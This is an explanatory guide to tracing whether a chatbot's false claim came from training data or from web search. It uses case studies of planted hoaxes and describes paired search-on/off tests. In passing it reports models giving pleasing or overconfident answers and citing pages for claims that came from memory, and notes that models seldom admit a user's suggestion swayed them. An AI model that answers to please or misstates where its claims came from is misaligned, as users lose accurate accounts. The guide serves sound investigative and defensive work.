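# How to Tell Whether an AI's False Claim Came from Its Training or from Live Search

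## Where a false claim can enter an AI's answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, which retain much of the training text's content. Most of the big chatbots can also search the web while answering, which gives the model text from the pages it finds along with the user's question. A false claim can come from the weights or from those pages. It looks the same in both cases, and a link after it is weaker evidence of where it came from than one might think.

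### One question, from training to answer

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of why models produce falsehoods, gives the example of an AI that answers "Who invented the light bulb?" by crediting Thomas Edison alone. Edison did much to develop and commercialise the bulb, but he was not its original inventor.

A false claim can enter a model during pretraining, sometimes years before a user asks about it. The developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, including books and websites, adjusting the weights so that it predicts each next word better. This training favors likely words and doesn't separately penalize false ones, so a misconception repeated on thousands of pages becomes a likely thing for the model to write. Alansari and Luqman call the result an imitative falsehood. Some publishers try to exploit this by putting out false claims in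 bulk so that AI systems will learn or retrieve them, a practice known as LLM grooming. The weights stay fixed after training, and a statement that was true at the model's training cutoff, the date after which no documents entered the training data, can be false when the user asks.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of examples and on human ratings of its answers. A false statement in the examples can end up in the model's weights, as it can in pretraining. Less obviously, the ratings can push the model to give definite answers when it has little basis for them, or answers that please the person asking, as Alansari and Luqman describe.

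The company that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. A museum might instruct its chatbot to credit Edison. Even an instruction with no factual content can determine which source the model follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence containing a wrong answer and varied only the instruction. All five gave the wrong answer practically every time when told to "use only the document". They gave it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to "use your own knowledge" with the same sentence still in view.

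A false claim can also come from the user's question. "In what year did Edison invent the light bulb?" wrongly assumes that Edison invented it. False claims can also come from memories, which are notes that some chatbots save from earlier conversations and add to later ones without the user typing anything.

The system must decide whether to search. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. A schoolbook question about light bulbs may not trigger a search, in which case the answer uses no search results. If the system does search, it usually rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and a search provider might receive "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Saved memories can affect the rewriting. A query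 like "Edison light bulb invention date" will bring back pages about Edison.

Search results may be wrong, out of date or planted. Some topics have little or no reliable material online, which researchers call a data void, and a single false page on such a topic may have no competition. When good and bad pages turn up together, the model does not choose between them very well. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that the strongest systems they tested failed mostly after retrieving the right evidence. In a controlled version of their test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right documents alone. Outdated pages lowered that to 64.6%. A harsher mix that included invented claims and old news under new dates, with web addresses hidden, lowered it to 34.0%. The models also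 relied on source labels. Accuracy fell by 23.6 points when the researchers swapped the source domains between good and bad documents without changing the text.

The order of results matters as well. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of fictional documents and swapped the positions of a right and a wrong one on the first results page. With the wrong document on top, nine of the ten models adopted its answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. (For the tenth, missing responses left even the direction unclear.)

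Last, the model writes the answer and attaches its citations. It may misread a table, or write a claim from memory and link to a page anyway. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured the use of memory in six small open models and traced to it between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these memory-based claims still carried a citation. The percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots, which use far larger models, but a link doesn't prove that a claim came from the linked page.

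### Names for the sources of error

*Parametric contamination* is a false claim, or a bias towards one, that training left in a model's weights (also called parameters). It is called pretraining contamination or fine-tuning contamination, depending on which stage introduced it. *Retrieval-time contamination* is a false claim that enters the answer from a document the system fetched while answering. Machine-learning papers more often use "contamination" for a different problem, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores.

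Several kinds of error fit neither term. A false premise in the question, a false instruction in the system prompt and a false note in the chatbot's memory all reach the model as text, but not through a web search made to answer the question. In *confabulation*, the model makes up a statement that no source asserted. Misreading a table also fits neither term, because the page itself was right.

Confabulation is easy to confuse with a falsehood stored in the model's weights, because both appear when the model has no documents. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbots with long-term memory, labels the two errors separately. The error is leakage from pretraining if the system retrieves nothing about the user and the model answers from its general knowledge of the world. If the model instead makes up the missing detail, such as that the user has two siblings, it has confabulated.

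Asking a question repeatedly helps distinguish a falsehood in the model's weights from an invention. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question in 20 paraphrases, collected 100 answers and tested their distribution statistically. They classed the model's knowledge as "consistent wrong" if one wrong answer dominated, which suggests a falsehood in the weights, and as "absent" if the answers were no different from uniform guessing, which suggests invention. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can also invent the same plausible answer many times.

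The origin of a false claim determines which repair will work, how long it will take and, in part, who is legally responsible. If the claim came from a web page, the repair can be quick. A developer who uses OpenAI's search tool can list up to 100 domains for it to exclude, so blocking a bad page takes hours at most once someone has identified it. If the claim is in the model's weights, blocking a website won't correct it. Someone has to train or edit the model, test it and release it again, which takes longer. If the developer has published the weights, copies with the old falsehood also stay in use on other people's machines.

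### What "came from" means

An everyday test for causes is to ask what would have happened without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives the basic form as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred"; the best-known theory of this kind is David Lewis's, from 1973. Chatbots need a version with degrees, since the model picks its words partly at random and the same question can produce different answers. So: a claim came from a source to the extent that the claim becomes less likely when that source changes and all else stays fixed. In symbols, with *s* for the source as it was and *s′* for the changed one,

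effect of *s* = P(claim | *s*, all else) − P(claim | *s′*, all else).

Suppose the chatbot credits Edison alone in 90 of 100 runs when its documents include a certain page, and in 20 of 100 after someone corrects that page. The effect of the page is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test whether a piece of supplied information influenced an answer that agrees with it. They remove the piece and ask the question four more times. They count the piece as influential if the same answer comes back at most once and as not influential if it comes back three or four times. If it comes back twice, the result is undecided. For training documents, the comparison is with a model trained without them, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines its task as predicting how such a model would behave.

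The formula leaves two things open, one of which is what the source is changed to. Abbas and colleagues replaced dates in the retrieved passages with false ones and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original date. Absurd dates were easier to reject. For one mid-sized model answering the same questions, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

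The investigator also has to decide what "all else" covers. A model without the Edison myth in its weights might write a different query and fetch different pages. If the investigator gives it the pages the original model fetched, the comparison shows how the weights affected the writing of the answer. If it runs a new search, the comparison also includes how the weights affected the search. Either comparison can be the right one to make, but their results can differ.

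### Joint and redundant causes

A false claim often has more than one origin, because the same weights that store the model's knowledge are also used to write the search query and evaluate the pages.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu kept the documents the same but had the user add a wrong guess, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The guess steered the searches of GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast OpenAI model. The share of trials in which it found any document with the right answer fell by 55.5 points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss with the same guess and documents. Luna's wrong answers therefore had at least two causes, the false suggestion and the model's tendency to follow it when searching.

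Retrieved pages can contribute to a false claim even when they don't contain it. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports a test that scored answers to 160 multi-step questions for confident confabulation. With no hints, the score was nearly the same without retrieved passages (0.594) as with them (0.613). After the researchers supplied one correct intermediate fact, the score was 0.534 without passages and 0.656 with them. The paper attributes this to passages that superficially supported steps the model had made up.

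The opposite problem arises when either source alone would produce the false claim. If the model's weights hold the Edison myth and the top search result repeats it, correcting only one of them doesn't change the answer, so the simple test counts neither as a cause. The rule of Zhou and colleagues does this by design, because it treats information as non-influential if it merely reinforces an answer the model would give anyway.

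The invented figures below give the share of answers with the false claim, depending on where the falsehood is present.

| Pattern | In weights and page | In weights only | In page only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone matter | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Page alone matters | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Joint causes | 90% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Redundant causes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% |

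With joint causes, correcting either source removes 80 points. The two effects add up to far more than the 85 points to be explained, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each source contributed. With redundant causes, correcting only one source removes nothing, while correcting both removes the 85 points.

Philosophers divide such cases into plain overdetermination and preemption, in which one of two sufficient routes produces the outcome and keeps the other from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats the stock example, in which Jim is both stabbed and poisoned. Lewis radically revised his theory of causation because of doubts about how it handled preemption. Another approach counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. By that standard, the page and the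 weights are both causes of the false claim.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes Chockler and Halpern's measure of how responsible each cause is for a result. In an 11–0 election, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to switch before that one vote decided the result, and the measure is 1/(5 + 1). By the same arithmetic, if the model's weights and one web page would each have been enough to produce the false claim, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With three more such pages, each of the five sources has a degree of 1/5.

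When a false claim could have come from either training or search, the practical solution is to set up the test so that one of them is ruled out. Xiao and Yu used fictional names so that their models could not have learned the answers in training. A *marker* works on the same principle. It is an invented name, phrase or number that someone places in a document so that, if it later appears in an answer, that document is the only likely source.

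### What each level of access allows

An investigator's access to the system determines which of these comparisons they can make. The tests below are ordered from least access required to most.

1. A user has the chat window. That is enough to repeat a question in fresh conversations, to compare *search-on* and *search-off* answers (the same question to the same model with its search tool available and unavailable) and to do *citation tracing*, which means following the links to see whether the cited page makes the claim and whether the answer depended on it. Asking the chatbot where it got the claim is a poor substitute. Nine of the eleven leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

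2. The API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, makes it practical to run hundreds of repetitions, block chosen websites or supply documents of one's own. It also exposes more of the search. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a record of searches and opened pages, and a list of every address the model consulted, often longer than the list of citations. A page can therefore have shaped an answer that never links to it.

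3. The operator's logs may hold the system prompt, the memories, the exact queries and the page text as it stood that day. With them one can replay a past answer and perform an *ablation*, the removal of one component, such as a document, to see what changes. *Context attribution* extends this to measure how much each passage contributed to a given statement. Hu and colleagues rerun a failed question with only the correct documents. If the model still fails, it has misread them; if it fails only when the other pages return, they distracted it.

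4. Someone with the weights can read the probability of each word with and without the documents, inspect the model's internal activity, or try *knowledge editing*, which changes a few weights so that the model states a different fact. Comparing *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points in training, can show when a claim appeared. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for telling memory from documents, and the best measured how the documents shifted the model's predictions at the disputed word. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they considered too inaccurate to act on.

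5. The training data allow a direct search for the claim, and *training-data attribution*, which estimates which documents made a given output more likely. The direct test is to remove a document and train the model again. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this takes a new training run for each document and still misses interactions between documents. The cheaper estimates have trouble with redundancy as well: in the benchmark of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, they got worse as the evidence recurred across the training data, and a popular falsehood recurs a great deal.

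## Recording the answer and dating the claim

Most ways of tracing a false claim involve asking the question again under different conditions, and the results mean little without a good record of the original answer. An investigator should make that record the same day, because models and web pages disappear. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro to developers in November 2025 and discontinued it on March 26, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Once the answer is recorded, the easiest test is to compare the date the claim first appeared with the date the model's training data ended.

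### What to save

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and the whole conversation before it, with any custom instructions and saved memories | The user's own words may have supplied the claim or hinted at it |
| The model's name and version, and the app or API | Training cutoffs differ between models |
| The search setting, and any sign that the model searched | A model with search available may not use it |
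| The search queries, if the service shows them | A slanted query brings back slanted pages |
| Every page the model opened, with its text that day | Publishers edit and delete pages |
| Date, time and time zone | The claim may be only hours old |
| Country and language | Search results vary with both |
| At least ten answers to the same prompt, each from a new conversation | A single answer may be a fluke |

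The model version can be hard to identify. In OpenAI's API, the name "GPT-5.2 Chat" refers to whichever version of GPT-5.2 ChatGPT is currently using, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat*. The same name can therefore refer to a different model a month later. Each full Claude model name refers to one fixed version, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. For a while, the model behind Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, was even harder to identify. When Google first added Gemini 3 to them in November 2025, it sent only the most difficult questions to the new model, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, so two people searching on the same day could get answers from different models.

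It's best to save the text of each web page as a file, not just the link, and to store a copy with a public web archive, which gives the copy a date that others can check. The saved text may still differ from what the model received, since a search tool may pass on only an excerpt or an older stored copy.

Ten answers are a minimum. A claim that appears in one answer out of five has an 11% chance of being missing from all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and a 1% chance of being missing from twenty. With some newer models, the only way to find out how likely the model was to make a claim is to ask many times and count how often the claim appears. Developers who use GPT-6.2, for example, have to omit the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the settings that return the probability of each word, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*.

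### The dating test

A model can't have learned a claim in pretraining if the claim first appeared after the training data ended. An investigator can therefore rule out pretraining if the earliest copy of the claim is newer than the latest cutoff the developer gives for the model. A claim older than the cutoff could have come from either pretraining or search.

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Google and ChatGPT repeated his claims within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

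Germain doesn't give model versions in the interview, but the likely ones all have cutoffs well before February 2026. The GPT-5.2 model used in ChatGPT has a cutoff of August 31, 2025, more than five months before the hoax. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reports that Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews on January 27, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists that model's cutoff as January 2025, about a year before the hoax. The speed is stronger evidence than the cutoffs, since no developer collects data, trains a large model and releases it within a day.

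The remaining possible sources are search and invention. A model could make up a ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists if someone asked for one, but it would be very unlikely to make up the same ranking as Germain's page. He also wrote a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, using officers he had invented. When his interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, the AI Overview named two of them, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Matches on invented details this specific point to search.

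The result applies only to the models of that time. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so if it repeats the hot-dog claim, the dating test can't rule out pretraining. By then, Germain had also written about the hoax for the BBC, and several blogs had picked it up. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first, but the AI she tested kept naming Germain. He thinks the extra coverage was probably the main reason. After that coverage, even an answer that clearly came from search might not have come from his original page.

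### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania in spring 2024. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts, the first on March 16, and two fake papers on a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. Chatbots described the disease as real, even though one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

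In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the made-up disease reached chatbots through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use for training. She later adds that chatbots are connected to the internet and take in information in real time. These are different explanations, and which is plausible depends on the date of the answer.

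The best-known answers date from April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". Pretraining could explain these answers only if the developers had collected the posts, trained on them and released the models within about six weeks. The Gemini 1.5 models, Google's newest at the time, had a training cutoff of November 2023. Pretraining is therefore a poor explanation for the early answers.

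Search is a better explanation, but the wording of the prompts matters too. Some named bixonimania, while others asked about eyelid discoloration from blue light. Copilot's remark could have been written about any unfamiliar disease name. If the Gemini prompt gave only the name, the blue light in Gemini's answer probably came from one of the planted pages. If the prompt mentioned blue light, the name would be the detail that points to those pages. We can't tell which applies without the exact prompts.

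The earlier conversation can also affect the answer. In some tests, Osmanovic Thunström began by describing only symptoms. The chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Someone who saved only her last message would have trouble reproducing the answer.

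Later answers could have come from either training or search. Gemini 2.0 had a training cutoff of June 2024, after the team had published all four documents, and a chatbot could still find them by searching. A peer-reviewed article that cited the fake research was another possible source for both.

A few pieces of evidence would have separated the routes:

- **A record of searches for each answer.** If a model gave the name and the cause without searching, and the user hadn't mentioned them, the claim was probably in its weights.
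- **The same prompts with search off**, put both to the model in question and to an older one with a cutoff before March 2024. The older model shows how often a chatbot will play along with an unknown disease name.
- **A check of the training data.** Common Crawl covers only part of the web. One of its engineers, in an interview with the Mozilla Foundation (2024), called its share of all web addresses "very, very small". Even if the posts are in the archive, a developer may have filtered them out before training.

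Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026. If their weights hadn't changed, the correction came from search or from something the operators added. The correction wouldn't show where the original error came from, because an accurate search result can override a falsehood in the weights.

Public incident databases don't necessarily preserve this evidence. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls the misinformation a "direct consequence" of the chatbots' training data and response generation, but gives no prompts, model versions or search settings that would support this.

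### Where the dating test goes wrong

The test depends on knowing the model's training cutoff, which some developers don't publish. In that case, the model's release date is a safe substitute, since the developer can't have trained that version on anything newer. Published cutoffs can also be ambiguous. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lists a "training data cutoff" of January 2026 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data. A rumor from October 2025 could therefore have come from training according to one page but not the other. The investigator should use the later date, because even a small number of recent documents could contain the rumor.

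Gemini 3.8 Flash has an official cutoff of March 2026, but its knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. If the model can't answer questions about one event from 2025, its training data may still include other material from that year.

Fine-tuning can add newer material after pretraining ends. Anthropic notes that the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and conversations that users have allowed it to train on, and Google DeepMind lists user interactions among the training data for Gemini 3 Pro. A rumor could enter a model this way if many users discussed it. Unannounced updates make this harder to notice, because an investigator who asks a question in March and repeats it in June may be testing a model that was fine-tuned in between. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to explain a claim that chatbots repeat within a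 day, such as Germain's, but it's a real possibility for one that they repeat six months later.

Parts of a claim may also be older than the whole, so it helps to date each part separately. The word "bixonimania" dates from 2024, but skincare companies were already warning that blue light from screens darkens the skin. A model could have learned that idea in pretraining and taken only the name from a web page. Germain's hoax seems to have had no such history. Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, although this data counts searches, not web pages.

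### Whether the model searched

Even a sound date comparison does not show whether the model used search. On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *WIRED* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen." *WIRED* considered this expected because that version's training data ended in September 2024.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they attributed the change to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search, and the decision may depend on more than the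 subject of the question. A Perplexity spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power.

The Tow Center's evidence is one repeated question, and there was more news to find on January 5 than on January 3. It is enough to show that a product with web search may answer without using it, and that asking again later may not reproduce what happened the first time. It doesn't establish how often chatbots fail to search.

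The investigator has to date the claim in the answer, which can be much older than the event in the question. In the Maduro answer, the false claim was that he was still in power. That had been true, and widely published, before the cutoff, so the claim could have come from pretraining even though he was captured after the cutoff.

### An altered system prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

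The dating test doesn't help here because people had been writing about the subject long before any cutoff, but the pattern of the answers is more useful. A search about baseball wouldn't normally return pages about South African farmers, and Grok had not been bringing up South Africa in such conversations a few days earlier. A sudden change across unrelated topics suggests that the operator is adding something to every conversation, though a new version of the model could look the same from the outside. xAI could tell which it was from its history of prompt changes, but the public has only xAI's account.

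A user who sees something similar can ask a few control questions on unrelated subjects within the same hour and add them to the incident record. If the false claim also appears in those answers, the system prompt is a more likely source than any web page.

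## Comparing answers with search on and search off

When dates and search records don't settle whether a false claim came from training or search, an investigator can compare the model's answers with search on and search off. If the claim appears only when the model can search, something about searching produces it. If it appears just as often without search, the model can make the claim without a web page. The main danger in this comparison is that turning search on or off may also change other things that affect the answers.

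### Setting up the pairs

The search-on and search-off runs should use the same model version, settings and prompts. The two system prompts in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) are a good template. They give the same date, description of the assistant and answer format, and the search version adds one sentence saying that the model has a web search tool. Both prompts should include the date because otherwise it might be available only to the model with search. It also helps to alternate between search on and search off on the same day, so that an unannounced model update affects both.

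The investigator should ask the question in several ways. "Who invented the light bulb?" is neutral, "Did Edison invent the light bulb?" names the claim, and "When did Edison invent the light bulb?" assumes it. Answers to the last kind should be counted separately, because they partly measure how readily the model goes along with the user. Wording also affects whether the model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on facts from two days of news in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for 98% to 99% of the questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but for only 77% to 82% of the others.

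With three phrasings, two settings and ten answers each, one claim takes 60 answers. Someone who doesn't know which setting produced an answer should then label it:

- **Repeats:** the answer states the false claim as true.
- **Rejects:** it calls the claim false or gives an answer that contradicts it.
- **Declines:** it gives no answer, or leaves the claim out.

Even with the links removed, an answer's length and tone can reveal whether search was on. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without search. The answers averaged 140 words with search and 87 without, and the proportion of tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" was 40% lower with search. This difference in tone can also distort the labels. If the model writes "Edison is perhaps the inventor" without search and "Edison is the inventor" with it, a lenient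 coder might count only the second as a repeat of the false claim. The claim would then seem to come from search, when only the tone had changed. The investigator should decide how to label hedged claims before anyone reads the answers.

"Declines" needs its own label because an omission can look like a correction. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on questions about pancreatic cancer, one model described the phases of clinical trials accurately with search off but didn't mention them with search on. A false claim can also disappear this way, even if the model found nothing that contradicts it.

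### The four outcomes

| Search on | Search off | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | The weights hold the claim | Web pages repeat it too, or the user's question suggests it |
| False | Not false | A web page supplied the claim | The model misread a correct page, or the switch changed its instructions |
| Not false | False | The weights hold the claim, or the model made it up, and search corrected it | With search on, the model left the claim out |
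| Not false | Not false | The original answer was a fluke | Someone has edited the page since, or the earlier conversation supplied the claim |

In practice these outcomes are matters of degree. A claim might appear in nine out of ten answers with search on and four out of ten with it off, which suggests that the model can produce the claim from its training alone but is more likely to do so after reading the pages it finds.

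A false claim that appears with search both on and off may have come from the question rather than from training or search results. For *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and put a false premise in a fifth of them, for instance by changing a surname or a date. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini both missed many of these premises, with or without retrieved documents. GPT-5 identified 24% from memory and 50.5% with documents, while GPT-4.1 mini identified 10% from memory and only 1.5% with documents.

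### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator collects 100 questions to which a chatbot has given false answers, asks each one several times with search on and several times with search off, and records whether most of the answers in each setting repeat the false claim.

| | Repeats with search off | Doesn't repeat with search off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeats with search on** | 12 | 26 | 38 |
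| **Doesn't repeat with search on** | 5 | 57 | 62 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The chatbot repeats 38% of the claims with search on and 17% with search off, a difference of 21 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 31 questions whose result changed. If search made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction. The actual split was 26 to 5, which gives

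(26 − 5)² / (26 + 5) = 441 / 31 ≈ 14.2.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance would produce a split this uneven about twice in 10,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 31 points.

Search may not have caused all 26 of the claims that appeared only with search on, because some answers vary from one run to the next. This random variation can make a claim appear only with search on or only with search off. If the five claims that appeared only with search off were all random, about five of the 26 probably were too. Repeating the test on those 26 questions would show which results recur. The investigator also needs 100 different questions, because 100 answers about Edison wouldn't show how search affects answers about other subjects.

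The comparison doesn't settle the source of the 12 claims that appeared in both settings. Suppose one of them is the Edison myth, and the model learned it in training. With search on, the model may have answered without searching, found accurate pages and ignored them, or found pages that repeat the myth and would have misled it even if it hadn't already learned it. All three would produce the same false answers in both settings. Turning search off shows that the model repeats the myth without the pages, but this experiment doesn't show whether the pages would mislead a model that hadn't learned the myth in training.

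If we take the 26 at face value, web pages made a difference in at least 26 of the 38 false answers with search on, and possibly in all 38. An investigator can use a search log to find the cases in which the model never searched. For the rest, the investigator has to remove or replace the documents the model retrieved.

### When documents change the answer

A difference in overall error rates combines two things, how often new information corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured them separately. They assembled 920 cases, each with a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, and two real web documents that gave opposite answers. They asked each model the question without a document, with the correct document and with the incorrect one, and calculated two conditional rates:

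over-reliance on memory = (wrong with no document *and* with the correct one) / (wrong with no document)

vulnerability to misleading context = (right with no document, wrong with the incorrect one) / (right with no document)

| Model | Over-reliance on memory | Vulnerability to misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Meditron3-8B, a version of it fine-tuned for medicine | 38.3% | 31.9% |

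The general model thus abandoned more than half of its right answers after reading one misleading document. The other rate's name may not describe what it measures, because a model that stays wrong after reading a correct document may have misunderstood the document rather than stuck to its memory. Misunderstanding was clearly common in the general model, whose accuracy fell from 77.9% with no document to 70.0% with the correct one.

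The instructions also changed, telling the models to answer from their "parametric knowledge" when they had no document and from the "given contextual knowledge" when they had one. Jeripity Venkata found that an instruction like that can greatly change how often a model adopts a wrong answer from a document, so the vulnerability rate partly measures how closely the models follow instructions. A chatbot that searches on its own may not have such an instruction.

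The same arithmetic works on the invented example. Of the 17 claims the chatbot repeated with search off, it repeated 12 (71%) with search on. Of the 83 it didn't repeat with search off, it repeated 26 (31%) with search on. But the 71% doesn't measure over-reliance on memory, because nobody made sure that the search returned correct pages.

Larger models can be misled as well. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognized 99.6% of the easiest false claims as misinformation when it saw them alone, but 62.6% after five rounds of fabricated evidence. For the hardest claims, the figure fell from 95.3% to 24.6%. The researchers designed this evidence to deceive models, so ordinary search results should do less damage. Still, a model can reject a claim almost every time without documents and accept it with them, which is the pattern to expect when a planted page is the source.

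### What the paired tests have found

Most published comparisons measure general accuracy and don't follow particular false claims. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, comes closest to the table in the worked example. He asked models 783 questions about dated facts that they could have learned in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of them, with these results:

| | Right with search off | Wrong with search off |
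|---|---|---|
| **Right with search on** | 210 | 295 |
| **Wrong with search on** | 33 | 143 |

Search corrected about nine answers for every one it spoiled, but an investigator still can't rule out search as the source of a false claim, because the claim may be in one of the 33 spoiled answers. For the 143 questions that Haiku got wrong both ways, a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show whether the model made the same error twice or gave one wrong answer from memory and a different one from a web page, so the coder should look for the particular claim.

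*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they didn't have enough information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims under three conditions: no search, the provider's own web search, and summaries of PolitiFact articles supplied by the researchers. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

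Without search or summaries, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. Adding the summaries raised these two search models' scores by another 0.16 and 0.24, respectively. According to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best setup with summaries scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them. Every summary included PolitiFact's rating, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied, so the models mostly had to find the answer in the text they were given.

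The results with search on are harder to interpret. OpenAI offered the search versions as separate models, so the large gains may come partly from differences between the models. With Google's Gemini models, DeVerna and colleagues could turn search on and off in the same model, and scores were lower with search on. But only 14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers with search on contained a link, so it's unclear how much the model used the web.

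Search has a smaller effect on more recent models' answers to ordinary factual questions. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) took questions from real chatbot conversations and used an automated fact-checker to score the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

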